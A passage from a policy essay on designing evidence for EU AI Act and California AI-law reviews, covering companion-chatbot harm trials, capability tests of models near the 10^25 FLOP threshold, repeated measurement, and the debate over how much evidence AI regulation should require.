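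The Commission has said that a companion chatbot with emotion recognition may already be high-risk, which allows an unusually close comparison between chatbots with and without that feature. A team could recruit adults who already intend to use a companion app and randomly assign them to a version that infers emotions from the user's voice or one that works only with text. The team would measure distress, dependence and self-harm with the same questionnaires in both groups after three and six months. It would need ethical approval and a way to help anyone in danger.

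If users of the text version suffered as much harm, leaving that version off the list would be hard to justify. A much lower rate of harm would count against listing it, and the team should specify in advance how much lower the rate would have to be.

The study would have to be large. With 3,000 people in each group and serious harm in about 4% of them, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about one percentage point. With 300 people in each group, it would be about three points, almost as large as the rate of harm, and the study could not support either conclusion. Recruiting in February and March 2027 would let the team publish three-month results by 1 September and six-month results in November.

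Legislators may have listed emotion recognition mainly to protect privacy and prevent discrimination, in which case finding equal psychological harm would address only part of the risk. The team could add questions about what personal data each version collects and how users are treated as a result.

Children should not take part in such an experiment, although much of the concern is about them. A California law signed in September, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. If the audit reports become public, they may give researchers some of the missing data on children.

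### How capable are models just below 10^25?

Testing the EU's compute threshold by comparing models just below it with models just above it would reveal very little. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that, other things being equal, small differences in training compute tend to go with small differences in performance. The two groups would therefore probably look alike wherever the Commission had put the threshold.

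A more useful study would compare models below the threshold with two fixed reference points, a leading model from 2023 and a leading model from today. A team could select about twelve models trained with between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and released at different times since 2024. It would test each one on tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, with the same tools and the same amount of computation at run time.

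| Result for models below 10^25 | What it would support |
|---|---|
| All are weaker than the 2023 leader | Keeping or raising the threshold |
| Newer ones match the 2023 leader but not today's | Lowering the threshold, if it should mark a fixed level of capability |
| One matches today's leader | A Commission decision on that model |

Tests of specific dangerous tasks would be more informative than a broad safety score. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research in which many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected general capability. The team should also record which models were distilled from larger ones, since the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the threshold. If only distilled models performed well, changing the counting rules might be better than lowering the threshold for everyone.

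The team has no review date to wait for, so it should publish as soon as it has reliable results and send them to the AI Office and members of the scientific panel.

### Measuring more than once

A single measurement can go out of date while officials wait to use it. Suppose a team tests the leading models in March 2027 for a cut-off on 1 October, and the Commission then postpones the whole schedule by nine months, moving the cut-off to 1 July 2028. At the growth rates Erben and colleagues report, the largest training runs would by then have grown six- to nine-fold since the test. If the team had repeated the test every six months, its newest results would be from March 2028, and the largest runs would have less than doubled between those results and the new cut-off.

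Repeating a study at regular intervals also helps when a review comes early. Newsom's September order gave a state agency less than two months to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. That was too little time to design and complete a substantial study, but a team that already repeated one regularly could have sent its latest results the same day.

Later rounds should cost less than the first if the team keeps its code, test questions and contacts. Some questions should stay private so that developers cannot train their models on them. When a test becomes too easy, the team should run the old and new versions together once so that officials can tell a real change in the models from a change in the test.

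### Late reviews and political decisions

One objection to this kind of planning is that reviews rarely happen on schedule. The Commission may even prefer to avoid them. Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese point out in *Closing the regulatory cycle?* that an evaluation can lead to changes the Commission does not want, or to the repeal of a law.

The cut-off for evidence may stay the same even if the report is late. The consultation for the first yearly review of the AI Act closed before the report was due, so a researcher who had taken more time in expectation of a delay would have missed it. It is safer to treat the cut-off as firm and the report date as uncertain. Delays reduce the value of a study because its benefits start later, and estimates of that value should allow for this.

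A more serious objection is that officials and legislators decide on political grounds and use evidence only when it suits them. The ban on sexual deepfakes partly supports this, since a scandal probably did more than the scheduled review to cause it.

*The (non-)use of ex post legislative evaluations by the European Commission* tested a version of this objection on three evaluations of EU laws, using documents and 19 interviews. The Commission followed all the recommendations in the evaluation on seeds and plant material, and most of those in the evaluation on cooperation between consumer authorities. It took no new legislative action after the animal welfare evaluation, which had recommended it. The Commission sometimes used a recommendation even when important political actors opposed it. It did not use an evaluation when it gave the subject low priority and also wanted to pass fewer laws.

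Three cases are a small sample, and the researchers deliberately chose high-quality evaluations. Still, the finding suggests that a team should look for signs that its topic is a priority before starting a study, because the Commission again wants to limit new legislation. One such sign is a place on the list of uses the Commission has promised to monitor. AI in general gets plenty of political attention, but that may not extend to motor insurance.

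Officials can also accept the evidence and still wait. After about two years of experience with the Digital Markets Act, the Commission decided in its review that it was "too early for legislative changes". A study of the AI Act is less likely to get this response if it measures harm directly, without depending on how the rules have worked.

Good measurements may also have more influence than the politics suggests. *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025), a report from Sweden's regulatory watchdog, Regelrådet, describes how the Commission's own scrutiny board judged the Commission's evaluations. The board found that their quality reached an all-time low in 2024 and that many relied too heavily on opinions from small, self-selected groups. A carefully measured result should stand out among such evidence, although officials may need help interpreting it if they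 are used to opinion data.

### Does targeting a review bias research?

Researchers who choose questions to fit a law may neglect harms that no law mentions and favor whatever is easy to count. Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence on AI already has this problem, because effects on society are much harder to study than a model's performance in a laboratory, and unprecedented harms leave no record. They add that companies disclose information selectively and fund much of the research. A review that relies on press reports of incidents could worsen this problem by rewarding researchers for counting more incidents.

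Registering a study plan makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result, but it does nothing about questions that nobody studies. Funders should therefore keep part of their budget for research that isn't planned around a review.

Leaving the choice of research questions entirely to researchers also introduces biases, however. In the US fine-particle programme, this was one reason for slow progress in identifying the most toxic particles. A legal test can draw attention to a neglected question, as long as it does not determine the result.

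### How much evidence should a rule need?

These practical questions reflect a dispute about how much evidence governments should have before they regulate AI. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policy should follow scientific understanding, and that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They called for research on marginal risk (the danger AI adds beyond existing technology) and for a plan that matches policies to different circumstances.

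Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. If companies do not have to disclose incidents or give outsiders access, the evidence will stay weak, and opponents of regulation can keep citing its weakness. Casper and colleagues compare this to how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. They want governments to begin with rules that help people identify and study risks, and they set out 15 goals for such rules. They also criticise Bommasani's group for not disclosing in its article that five members had company affiliations.

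The undisclosed affiliations are a fair reason to read the article carefully, but they do not show that its argument is wrong. People who ask for evidence also do not always oppose regulation. Bommasani wrote about the subject again in *Science* in 2025 with a larger group, which *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) lists. It included Alondra Nelson, one of the experts behind California's November recommendations.

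Casper and colleagues have the better argument on disclosure and reporting duties. These cost companies relatively little, and without them later reviews will have little to examine. Bommasani's standard is more convincing for bans, which can destroy a lawful business. Review clauses narrow the disagreement somewhat, because a government can act on moderate evidence if it has a realistic way to correct a mistake. This works only if reviews can loosen rules as well as tighten them, but most respondents to the EU's first yearly review did not support removing any use from the high-risk list.

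A researcher can make both arguments in one submission. The team estimating training compute, for example, could report how accurate outsiders' estimates are and ask California to require the two or three disclosures that would have reduced the error most. Those disclosures would give the next review better evidence even if the Legislature left the threshold unchanged.
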